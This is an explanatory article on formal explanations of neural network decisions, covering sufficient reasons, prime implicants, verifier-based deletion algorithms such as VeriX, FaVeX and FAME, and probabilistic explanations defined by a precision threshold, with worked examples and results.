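# Formal explanations of neural network decisions with probabilistic guarantees

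## What a formal explanation of a network's decision is

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features whose values provably determine the output. Suppose a bank feeds loan applications to a network as lists of numbers, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and the network outputs "refuse" for one applicant. Income and debt are a formal explanation of that output if there is a proof that the network outputs "refuse" for every application with the same income and debt, whatever the other entries are.

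*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), one of the two papers from which the field grew, uses a refused loan as an opening example. It notes that legal systems need to know why a decision like this was made to assign blame and responsibility. The proof in a formal explanation concerns only the network, so it does not show that the refusal was fair or that people with the applicant's income and debt tend not to repay.

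### The definition

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes. A neural network can be used as a classifier, for instance by taking the class with the highest output score. An input x = (x1, …, xn) has n features, each with its own set of possible values, and the input domain is the set of all combinations of those values. For black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, n is 256 and the domain contains 2²⁵⁶ images, nearly all of which are noise.

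A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for the output f(x) when this condition holds:

for every z in the input domain that agrees with x on S, f(z) = f(x).

An input z agrees with x on S if z_i = x_i for every feature i in S. The other features of z may take any values in their domains, including combinations that never occurred in the training data.

The set of all n features is always a sufficient reason, because only x agrees with x on every feature, so small sets are more informative. A sufficient reason is *subset-minimal* when no proper subset of it is also a sufficient reason. Checking this takes only one test per feature. If S is a sufficient reason, so is every set that contains S, because any input that agrees with x on the larger set also agrees with x on S. So if removing each feature on its own leaves a set that is not a sufficient reason, removing more features cannot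 produce one.

A subset-minimal explanation is not always the *smallest* one, meaning the one with the fewest features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which feature 1 guarantees the class by itself, while features 2 and 3 guarantee it only together. Both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal, but only {1} is smallest.

These sets have several names. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls any set that meets the condition a "weak abductive explanation" and a subset-minimal one an "abductive explanation". Shih and colleagues call a subset-minimal set a "PI-explanation", short for prime implicant explanation. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, also requires a "sufficient reason" to be minimal.

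The choice of input domain affects both the explanation and the guarantee. If the domain includes every combination of feature values, the guarantee must also cover impossible cases, such as a twenty-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. A single impossible case with a different output can mean that the explanation needs an extra feature. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) therefore includes known constraints on the inputs in the definition, which makes explanations shorter. Boumazouza and colleagues instead restrict the domain to a neighbourhood of x, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The condition is then easier to meet, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the neighbourhood.

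### A neuron with three inputs

A small example is a single neuron with three Boolean inputs (each 0 or 1), which outputs 1 when x1 − x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. It has eight possible input combinations.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 − x2 + 2·x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
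| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At x = (1,1,1), the output is 1. Fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 makes the sum 3 − x2, which is at least 2 for either value of x2, so {1,3} is a sufficient reason. Both features are needed, because freeing feature 3 allows the input (1,1,0), where the output is 0. Freeing feature 1 allows (0,1,1), where the output is also 0. These two counterexamples also rule out {1,2} and {2,3}, so {1,3} is the only subset-minimal explanation at this input, and therefore the smallest one.

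The same neuron has different explanations for other inputs. The input (1,0,1) has two subset-minimal explanations, {1,3} and {2,3}, because when x3 = 1, either x1 = 1 or x2 = 0 is enough to guarantee the output. At (1,1,0), where the output is 0, feature 3 is enough by itself because the sum never exceeds 1 when x3 = 0.

### The difference from importance scores

Most explanation tools in wide use give each feature a number instead of proving anything about a set. LIME samples inputs close to x, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple model to them, whose coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a concept from game theory. With v(S) for the average output over the inputs that agree with x on S, the score of feature i is

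Σ over all S without i of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The score is a weighted average of how much the expected output changes when feature i is added to the features already known. For the neuron at (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally likely, the scores are 7/24 for feature 1, −1/12 for feature 2 and 5/12 for feature 3. The order is sensible, but a reader can't tell from the scores that the values of features 1 and 3 are enough to determine the output.

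Scores can also mislead. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a small regression tree with three features in which the value of feature 1 fixes the output at 1/2, whatever the other two are. The exact SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, −0.0625 for feature 2 and −0.25 for feature 3. These scores are correct as averages, but a reader could wrongly take the 0 to mean that feature 1 had no part in the decision. In practice, SHAP also usually approximates its scores, and LIME uses only the inputs it samples, so neither proves anything about unseen inputs. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey mentions a case in which a method without guarantees produced an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

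### SAT, P and NP

Eight inputs fit in a table, but with n Boolean features the table has 2ⁿ rows, so a proof about all of them has to come from logical reasoning. The standard form of the problem is *satisfiability* (SAT), the task of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one assignment of values.

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when "x3 and (x1 or not x2)" is true. To test whether {1,3} is a sufficient reason at (1,1,1), we check whether any assignment satisfies "x1 and x3 and not (x3 and (x1 or not x2))". None does, which proves that {1,3} is sufficient. For {3} alone, the corresponding formula is "x3 and not (x3 and (x1 or not x2))", which is satisfied by x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, the counterexample found above.

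A *SAT solver* is a program that either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Modern solvers search by trial and, at each contradiction, add a condition that stops the search from repeating the same mistake. According to Marques-Silva, they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether a proposed assignment makes the formula true. SAT is also NP-complete because every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.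 Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

A single counterexample z shows that S is *not* a sufficient reason, and checking z takes one run of the network. No comparably short certificate is known in general for showing that S *is* one. These classes describe worst-case hardness, and Marques-Silva stresses that solvers often handle large problems well even when they are hard in theory. But the same survey lists neural networks among the classifiers for which existing algorithms are also slow in practice, at least at large scale.

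### From prime implicants to neural networks

Formal explanations build on the *prime implicant*, a concept much older than explainable AI. A prime implicant of a Boolean function is a minimal setting of some of its variables that forces the function to output 1. The neuron has two, "x1 = 1, x3 = 1" and "x2 = 0, x3 = 1". Darwiche traces the concept to papers of the 1950s by Quine and McCluskey on simplifying Boolean functions. Engineers later used it to minimise circuits, diagnose faults and find the smallest combinations of events that make a system fail. Prime implicants describe the whole function, so explaining one decision means selecting those that match the input. When the output is 0, the explanation uses the prime implicants of the negated function instead.

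Shih and colleagues brought this to machine learning in 2018, for Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. Their method first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of successive feature tests that gives the same yes-or-no answer as the classifier on every input, and then extracts the prime implicants from the diagram. One of their examples decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. The decision for an applicant with a "yes" on all four has three explanations. Work experience and good grades are sufficient together, and so is each of two sets of three features. An applicant who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades, is rejected, and the only explanation is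 the failed exam together with the poor grades.

A year later, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) derived the same notion from *abduction*, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. The network, written as a set of constraints, is the background theory; the feature values are the hypotheses, and the output is the observation. A minimal set of feature values that entails the output is then a prime implicant explanation. This method needs only a solver that can check whether a given set of feature values entails the output, not a compiled copy of the classifier, which can grow exponentially in size. The algorithms built on network verifiers rely on the same kind of check.

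Shih et al. and Ignatiev et al. both explained how their classifiers labelled the same voting record, that of a Republican member of the US House of Representatives on 16 issues. Shih et al.'s Bayesian classifier had 30 subset-minimal explanations for the label "Republican", and the two shortest needed 9 of the 16 votes. Ignatiev et al. trained four neural networks on the voting data and got explanations of 3 to 5 votes. They suggested that networks may generalise better than Bayesian classifiers, but one record is weak evidence for that. The comparison does not favour either method of explanation, since both are exact and the explanations differ in length because the classifiers compute different functions.

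### Cost and length

The 2019 experiments also exposed two difficulties that researchers have worked on since. The first is that exact explanations can take a long time to compute. On tabular data with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer and at most 20 neurons, Ignatiev and colleagues usually found a subset-minimal explanation in under a second. They then trained similarly small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 784 pixels. Finding one explanation took about 53 seconds on average with a solver for mixed integer linear programming, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers that extend SAT to arithmetic found no explanation for any image within an hour.

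Smallest explanations are even harder to compute. The general problem is hard for a complexity class believed to lie above NP, and no solver found a smallest explanation for any digit image within an hour. In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues still named the amount of computation required as the obstacle to formally explaining large networks. Their method handles a ResNet, a deep image classifier, by using cautious bounds on the output instead of exact reasoning. The guarantee is sound, but the explanation may keep features that an exact method would drop.

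The second difficulty is that explanations can be long. Those for the digit images kept 64% of the pixels on average, about 500 of 784, and those for the tables kept about 60% of the features. Darwiche reports a much shorter one, from a network that separates the digits 0 and 1 in images of 256 pixels, where three white pixels were enough to guarantee a 0. But the definition does not limit an explanation's length, and Marques-Silva concedes that in some domains explanations are much longer than a human decision-maker can take in.

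Explanations grow large mainly because the condition must hold "for every z". A single image that changes the output can force another pixel into the explanation, however unlikely that image is. One response is to require only that the output stay the same with at least a stated probability when the remaining features vary at random. The probability that the output stays the same is called the precision of the feature set.

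## Explanations that hold without exception

Most neural networks take real numbers as inputs, so a proof that a feature set is a sufficient reason has to cover infinitely many inputs. A *neural network verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and either proves that the property holds everywhere in the region or returns an input where it fails. When the verifier tests a feature set S at an input x, the region is the set of inputs that agree with x on S, and the property is that the network still predicts the class f(x).

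### How a verifier answers one query

Verifiers usually start by bounding the network's outputs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Class A scores h1 + h2 and class B scores h1 − h2. At x = (0.7, 0.2) the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network outputs A.

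If x1 stays at 0.7 while x2 takes any value in its range, h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and h2 between 0.2 and 0.5. A therefore scores at least 1.1 and B at most 1.0. The class cannot change, so {1} is a sufficient reason.

Intervals like these can be too wide for a proof. If x2 could go up to 0.6, the same arithmetic would give A at least 1.0 and B at most 1.2. These ranges overlap, although A always exceeds B by 2·h2, which is at least 0.2. The arithmetic misses this because it uses a low h1 for one score and a high h1 for the other. Stronger verifiers avoid this error by carrying linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of plain intervals.

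The errors that remain come from ReLU neurons whose input can have either sign. *Branch and bound* splits the query into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes new bounds for each. Enough splitting settles any query, but the number of cases can double with each neuron split. Tools therefore set a time limit, and some queries end without an answer.

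### One pass through the features

The standard way to find an explanation is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with S containing all n features.
2. Take a feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove i from S. Otherwise keep i.
4. Stop when every feature has had one turn.

The set S remains sufficient throughout, because a feature is removed only after the verifier proves that the remaining features are sufficient. If the verifier answers every query, the final set is also subset-minimal. When a feature i in the final set S was tested, the current set S′ contained S, and the verifier found a counterexample for S′ without i. Every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient, so if S without i were sufficient, S′ without i would be too. The counterexample shows that it is not, so i cannot be removed from S. This argument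 fails for probability thresholds below 1, because a superset can then miss the threshold even when the smaller set meets it.

When a query times out, the algorithm keeps the feature. The result is still a sufficient reason, but it may no longer be subset-minimal.

The order in which the algorithm tests the features affects the result. In the earlier example where {1} and {2,3} are both subset-minimal, testing feature 1 first leads to {2,3} and testing it last leads to {1}. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023), from which most later tools descend, runs this algorithm on images and first tests the pixels to which the output is least sensitive. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) found that explanations on MNIST, a data set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, averaged 153 pixels with such an order and 231 with the pixels in plain sequence.

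### How far the freed features may move

In the small network above, x2 could take any value in its range. Most tools for images let each freed feature move only a distance r from its value in x. (The papers write ε for this radius.) A set S is then a *distance-restricted* explanation if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that satisfies

z_i = x_i for i in S, and |z_i − x_i| ≤ r for i not in S.

The deletion algorithm and the proof above apply unchanged, since only the region is different. A small region makes the verifier's bounds tighter and the explanations shorter.

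The smaller the radius, the less the guarantee covers. For MNIST, Bassan and colleagues used r = 0.01. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. A black pixel outside the explanation can turn slightly grey without changing the class, but the proof doesn't cover what happens if it turns white. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used r = 0.001. If those pixel values also run from 0 to 1, this is less than one step, so the region contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store.

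At a small enough radius r, even the empty set is usually sufficient, because no change within r alters the class. This shows that the network is robust near x but doesn't explain its decision. The length of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the radius the user picks. In Bassan and colleagues' tests on one MNIST network, the average length rose from 59 pixels at r = 0.007 to 219 at r = 0.012. A set that is sufficient at one radius is sufficient at every smaller one but may not be at larger ones, so a shorter explanation at a smaller radius is not evidence of a better method.

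### Fewer queries

One pass over an MNIST image takes 784 verifier queries, and each may be hard. It is unsound to save time by testing all features separately, in parallel, and then freeing every feature that passes. In the example with {1} and {2,3}, features 1 and 2 would each pass, but freeing both leaves {3}, which is not sufficient.

Testing a block of features together avoids the problem. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tests whether a whole block can be left out of the explanation, and if the proof fails, it halves the block and tries again. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a tool that begins in the same way but gives block queries only a tenth of the usual time limit. As soon as a block of one feature fails, FaVeX tests the remaining features one by one. Few long runs of harmless features are left by then, because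 FaVeX sorts the features to put those most likely to be harmless first. For a small network trained on traffic signs, this switch alone cut the average time from 56 to 26 seconds.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, can free a large set with a single computation of bounds. Let c be the class of x. For each rival class i, a verifier's linear bounds give an upper limit on the rival's score minus the score of c. The limit has a base value b_i, which is negative when the bounds are tight enough to be useful, and a worst-case contribution c_ij ≥ 0 from each freed feature j. The features in a set A can all be freed together if

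b_i + Σ over j in A of c_ij ≤ 0, for every rival class i.

Each rival class thus has a limit of −b_i, and every freed feature uses up part of each limit. Finding the largest set of features that stays within every limit is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with three or more classes. FAME instead frees features in order of the largest share each uses of any limit, smallest first. Suppose the limits for two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features use up (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME frees the third feature and then the first. The second cannot be freed, because it would bring the total for the first rival to 12. In a single round, this greedy choice came within nine features of the optimum on average and took about a tenth of the time.

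Bounds that allow every feature to move at once are often too loose to free any features. FAME therefore computes bounds that allow at most m features to move at once, frees up to m features, and repeats the step with the freed features also allowed to move. On ResNet-2B, an image classifier with two residual blocks, one round freed 5.5 of 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476.

### Cheaper queries

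The other way to save time is to make each query easier. Successive queries differ by one or a few features, so FaVeX reuses work from the previous query. It starts branch and bound from that query's case splits, and it looks for a counterexample near the input that came closest to being one, changing only the newly freed features. This search accounted for most of the gain on the smallest networks. Reusing the splits cut the time by more than 40% on two slightly larger networks but did not help on convolutional networks, where a split that works for one query seldom works for the next.

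Gomes and colleagues speed up the method that Ignatiev and colleagues introduced in 2019, which sends every query to a solver for mixed integer linear programming. They first try the interval arithmetic shown above and call the solver only if that fails. Even a failed attempt can simplify the solver's problem. If the intervals show that a neuron's input is always positive, the neuron just passes its input on, and if the input is never positive, the neuron outputs 0. In both cases the problem has one fewer yes-or-no variable. On two sets of digit images, this removed 52% to 68% of these variables. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts the range of an input feature into slices and simplifies the network in a similar way on each. This reduced the time by up to 40% for deeper networks, but on small ones the extra work often took more time than it saved.

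Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by removing hidden neurons that behave alike over the region. They replace the neurons' effect on the next layer with an interval that covers all values those neurons could have contributed. The reduced network outputs ranges of scores instead of single scores, and these ranges always contain the original network's scores. So if the lowest score of the chosen class is higher than the highest score of every other class, the feature set is sufficient for the original network too.

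If the proof fails on the reduced network, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original one. If the class changes, the feature must stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step. In a toy network with three inputs, feature 3 alone is a sufficient reason, but the proof fails with all three hidden neurons merged because the score ranges of the two classes, 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, overlap. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds. For traffic signs, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

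### Lengths, times and what the experiments prove

In the table, GTSRB is a data set of German traffic signs, and Digits contains 64-pixel images. Lengths and times are averages per explanation. The experiments ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Network | Data | Radius | Length | Time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX | 2 hidden layers of 10 | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s | sufficient |
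| FaVeX | 2 hidden layers of 10 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 26 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX | 2 hidden layers of 50 | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX | 2 hidden layers of 50 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 30 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX | 2 hidden layers of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 s | sufficient |
| FaVeX | convolutional, 3 layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min | sufficient |
| FaVeX | convolutional, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 462 | 19 min | sufficient |
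| FaVeX | convolutional, 7 layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min | sufficient |
| FaVeX | convolutional, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 109 min | sufficient |
| Merging | 7 hidden layers of 200 | MNIST | 0.01 | 204 after 100 s | 122 s in full | sufficient |
| Merging | convolutional, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 after 1,000 s | 20 min in full | sufficient |
| Merging | convolutional, 4 layers | GTSRB | 0.01 | 231 after 10,000 s | 171 min in full | sufficient |
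| FAME, then VeriX+ | 2 hidden layers of 10 | MNIST | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s | subset-minimal |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | small convolutional | MNIST | 0.05 | 114 | 34 s | subset-minimal |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | 2 hidden layers of 10 | GTSRB | 0.01 | 333 | 9 s | subset-minimal |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | small convolutional | GTSRB | 0.01 | 322 | 138 s | subset-minimal |
| FAME alone | ResNet-2B | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 548 or 783 | 32 min | sufficient |
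| Intervals, then solver | 6 layers of 12 | Digits | full range | not reported | 2 s | subset-minimal |
| Intervals, then solver | 6 layers of 8 | MNIST | full range | not reported | 126 s | subset-minimal |

FAME's bounds are conservative, so the explanation it produces may not be subset-minimal. On the four small networks, a final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier makes it so. This run removed fewer than nine features on average, so it mainly served to prove that the explanations were subset-minimal. VeriX+ alone produced longer explanations on three of the four networks, for example 280 pixels instead of 224 on the first, but a shorter one on the fully connected traffic-sign network (313 features instead of 333). All these explanations are subset-minimal, but their sizes differ because the two procedures free features in different orders. The differences show how far a subset-minimal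 explanation can be from the smallest one.

On ResNet-2B, the exact verifier ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues report 476 freed pixels after the repeated rounds but 241 for the complete procedure, even though the last step can only free more pixels. They don't explain the difference, so the table gives two lengths.

The five FaVeX results for fully connected networks may well be subset-minimal, but De Palma and colleagues do not report how many queries timed out. For the traffic-sign network with layers of 50, variants of the method that should have returned identical sets returned sets with average lengths between 286.99 and 287.02, which suggests that a few queries timed out.

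Plain deletion worked poorly on the convolutional networks. On the 7-layer network, which has 230,000 ReLU neurons, it ran for about four hours per MNIST image and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It never found a counterexample, so every pixel in those explanations was there because a query had timed out. FaVeX therefore has a second mode, which produced the convolutional results in the table. When a query times out, FaVeX marks the feature as unknown and keeps it in the explanation, but still lets it vary in later queries. This enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the 7-layer network, 207 of the 457 pixels in the MNIST explanations had one, averaged over only three images.

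Such a counterexample does not prove that the pixel is needed, because it may depend on changes to unknown pixels, which the final explanation holds fixed. De Palma and colleagues give a nine-feature example in which this mode finds a counterexample for feature 8, although plain deletion proves that the feature can be removed.

Merging neurons cut the time of a full run by 36% to 56%. Bassan and colleagues prove that a full run ends with the same subset-minimal set as plain deletion, but the lengths in the table come from runs that they stopped early. The proof also assumes that the verifier can decide every query on the original network. Their verifier computes bounds on the outputs, and two of their three networks use smooth sigmoid neurons, to which exact methods built on ReLU do not apply. Their method took 36 seconds per explanation on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera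 images, compared with 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. Differences in verifiers and hardware probably explain some of that gap.

They also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that choose a feature set by sampling. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of its sets were sufficient even at r = 0.01, and only 22% of those from SIS were. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS.

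Gomes and colleagues give the strongest guarantee in the table, because their freed features can take any value in their domain. Their networks are tiny. On Digits, the time per explanation fell from 19 seconds to 2. On MNIST, it fell from 459 seconds to 126 for a network with six layers of 8 neurons, but rose from 73 seconds to 122 for one with four such layers. The solver accounted for almost none of the new total, so most of the time went into computing intervals and rewriting constraints.

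### Networks that add up separate contributions

None of these methods finds the smallest explanation, which for a general network can take exponentially many queries. The problem becomes much easier if the network has a suitable structure. A *neural additive model* computes its score as

F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n),

where each f_i is a small network with a single input, and the sign of the score determines the class. Let Δ_i be the most that feature i can push the score towards the other class when it moves within the allowed region. The features don't interact, so the worst case for a set of freed features is the sum of their individual worst cases. S is therefore sufficient exactly when the Δ_i of the features outside S add up to no more than the distance of F(x) from zero.

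This is the same budget calculation as in FAME, but with exact worst-case drops in the score and only one budget. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives the smallest explanation. With a score of 5 and worst-case drops of 1, 2, 2.5 and 4, the first two features can be freed and the other two form the smallest explanation, because freeing any three could lower the score by at least 5.5. The verifier only has to bound each Δ_i closely enough to sort the features and find where the budget runs out. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), a logarithmic number of queries is enough, but a later paper from the same group, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), describes the number as linear.

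Purely additive models cannot represent interactions, such as a debt that matters more when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues allow components that take several features at once. They prove that finding the smallest explanation is then again as hard as for general networks, even if every component takes at most a fixed number of features. The difficulty comes from features that appear in more than one component. Suppose two components share feature 2. When it is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the explanation can omit feature 2, but adding each component's worst case gives −4.

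One solution is to test sets with the pessimistic sum. Every set that passes this stricter test is a sufficient reason, and the algorithm finds the smallest set that passes, though a smaller sufficient reason may exist. The other solution applies when the interactions are sparse. It merges components that share features, so that no two of the resulting groups have a feature in common. If all the groups are small, the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient reason of the original model.

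Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular data sets at r = 0.1, with components of at most two features. In the sparse case, their explanations were shorter on average than the deletion algorithm's on every data set, and faster to compute on seven. On HELOC, which covers home-equity credit, they contained 21% of the features and took about 12 minutes, while deletion kept at least 55% and took about 50 minutes. With the stricter test, the results on length were mixed. On COMPAS, which covers reoffending, it kept 51% of the features, compared with 40% for deletion in sensitivity order. Both approaches require a network with this structure from the start, so they cannot explain the decisions of an ordinary network that is already in use.

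## Explanations that hold with a stated probability

An exact explanation must rule out every exception, however rare. Suppose a network classifies black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and a handful of pixels settle the class unless a certain 5 × 5 pattern appears anywhere in the image, which changes the output. The image has room for 25 separate 5 × 5 squares. If an explanation left a whole square free, the pattern could appear there, so an exact explanation has to fix at least one pixel in every square. Yet the pattern appears in fewer than one in 50,000 images of random pixels.

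Real networks have weaknesses of this kind. An *adversarial patch* is a small pattern designed to change a classifier's output wherever it appears in an image. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that exact explanations therefore have to cover large parts of an image, even when the object that led to the decision is small. For this reason, they propose allowing a small probability of exceptions.

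Shorter explanations are also easier to understand. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological studies in which people could hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory but relate only four or five variables to each other.

### Precision

The *precision* of a feature set S is the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. Let D be a probability distribution over the inputs. Then

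prec(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ], with z drawn from D.

S is a *probabilistic sufficient reason* if prec(S) ≥ T, where T is a threshold that the user chooses. If D makes all inputs equally likely, precision is a ratio of two counts:

prec(S) = (number of z that agree with x on S and have f(z) = f(x)) / (number of z that agree with x on S).

Wäldchen and colleagues use this ratio for Boolean features and call S a "δ-relevant set", where δ is the threshold T. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses it for features with any finite number of values and calls S a "weak probabilistic abductive explanation".

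If there are finitely many inputs, all of them possible under D, a precision of 1 means that there are no exceptions, so the threshold T = 1 yields the exact sufficient reason. The precision of the empty set is the share of all inputs that receive the class f(x). If a network refuses 96% of all loan applications, the empty set qualifies as an explanation of any refusal at T = 0.95. This explanation meets the definition but gives the applicant no information, so T has to be well above the class's share of inputs.

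One can also fix the number of features and look for the set with the highest precision, instead of fixing T and looking for a small set. Koriche and colleagues illustrate this with an invented loan approval. An exact explanation needs six conditions, including the applicant's citizenship and the age of the account. With a limit of two conditions, the best choice is an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. The network would turn down 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, so the precision is 0.98.

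Izza and colleagues measured how much shorter explanations become when they are allowed a small probability of failing. They trained seven *binarized neural networks*, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images. Exact explanations contained 19 to 30 pixels on average, depending on the network. At T = 0.99, the averages fell to between 9 and 13 pixels.

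### The neuron again

The neuron from the first section outputs 1 when x1 − x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 2, so it outputs 1 at the input (1,1,1). The table lists the precision of every feature set at this input, assuming all eight inputs are equally likely.

| Features held fixed | Inputs that agree | Of these, output 1 | Precision | At least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | no |
| {1} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | no |
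| {2} | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | no |
| {3} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | yes |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| {1,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| {2,3} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The exact explanation needs features 1 and 3. At T = 0.7, feature 3 alone is enough, because only one of the four inputs with x3 = 1 gives the output 0.

But the larger set {2,3} does not qualify, because precision is *not monotone* and adding a feature to a set can lower it. With feature 3 fixed, the output is always 1 when x2 = 0 and is 1 half the time when x2 = 1, so the precision of {3} is the average, (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. The input being explained has x2 = 1, so adding feature 2 to the set lowers the precision to 1/2.

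Adding features can also lower precision whenever an input contains evidence against the class the network assigns to it. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, which a network labels "cat". A set of pixels that covers the cat may have high precision, but adding the dog's pixels lowers it.

Exact explanations escape this problem because an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every one of them is 1.

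### Locally minimal, subset-minimal and smallest

A set of features is *locally minimal* if it meets the threshold and removing any single feature takes it below the threshold. It is *subset-minimal* if it meets the threshold and no proper subset does. Testing the removal of each feature on its own is enough to establish that an exact explanation is subset-minimal, but it establishes only that a probabilistic explanation is locally minimal.

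Suppose a bank's network approves a card payment if the card and the shop are both from the bank's own country or both from abroad. The two features are the card's country and the shop's country, and each takes one of ten equally likely values, including the home country. The network approves a payment with a domestic card in a domestic shop. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1. Fixing only one gives 0.1, because the other has to be domestic by chance. Fixing neither gives 0.82, because both are domestic with probability 0.01 and both foreign with probability 0.81. At T = 0.8, the set of both features is locally minimal, because removing either one lowers the precision to 0.1. It is not subset-minimal, because the empty set also meets the threshold.

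A single neuron with independent inputs cannot produce such a case. Each input either supports the output or counts against it, regardless of the other inputs, so removing several helpful features can never be better than removing one. In the payment example, the effect of the card's country depends on the shop's country, and a network needs a hidden layer to represent that.

As with exact explanations, a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest, and the set a deletion algorithm finds depends on the order of its tests. In a small example decision tree from Izza and colleagues, {3} and {1,2} are both subset-minimal at T = 0.7, with precisions of 0.7 and 0.75 respectively.

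One pass through the features does not even guarantee local minimality. For the neuron at T = 0.7, take the order 1, 2, 3:

1. Removing feature 1 leaves {2,3}, with precision 0.5, so feature 1 stays.
2. Removing feature 2 leaves {1,3}, with precision 1, so feature 2 goes.
3. Removing feature 3 leaves {1}, with precision 0.5, so feature 3 stays.

The pass ends with {1,3}, although feature 1 could now be removed, since {3} has precision 0.75. Feature 1 failed its test only because feature 2 was still in the set. Izza and colleagues' algorithm makes a single pass, so its result may not be locally minimal even if every precision is exact. Repeating the pass until no feature can be removed solves this but requires more tests.

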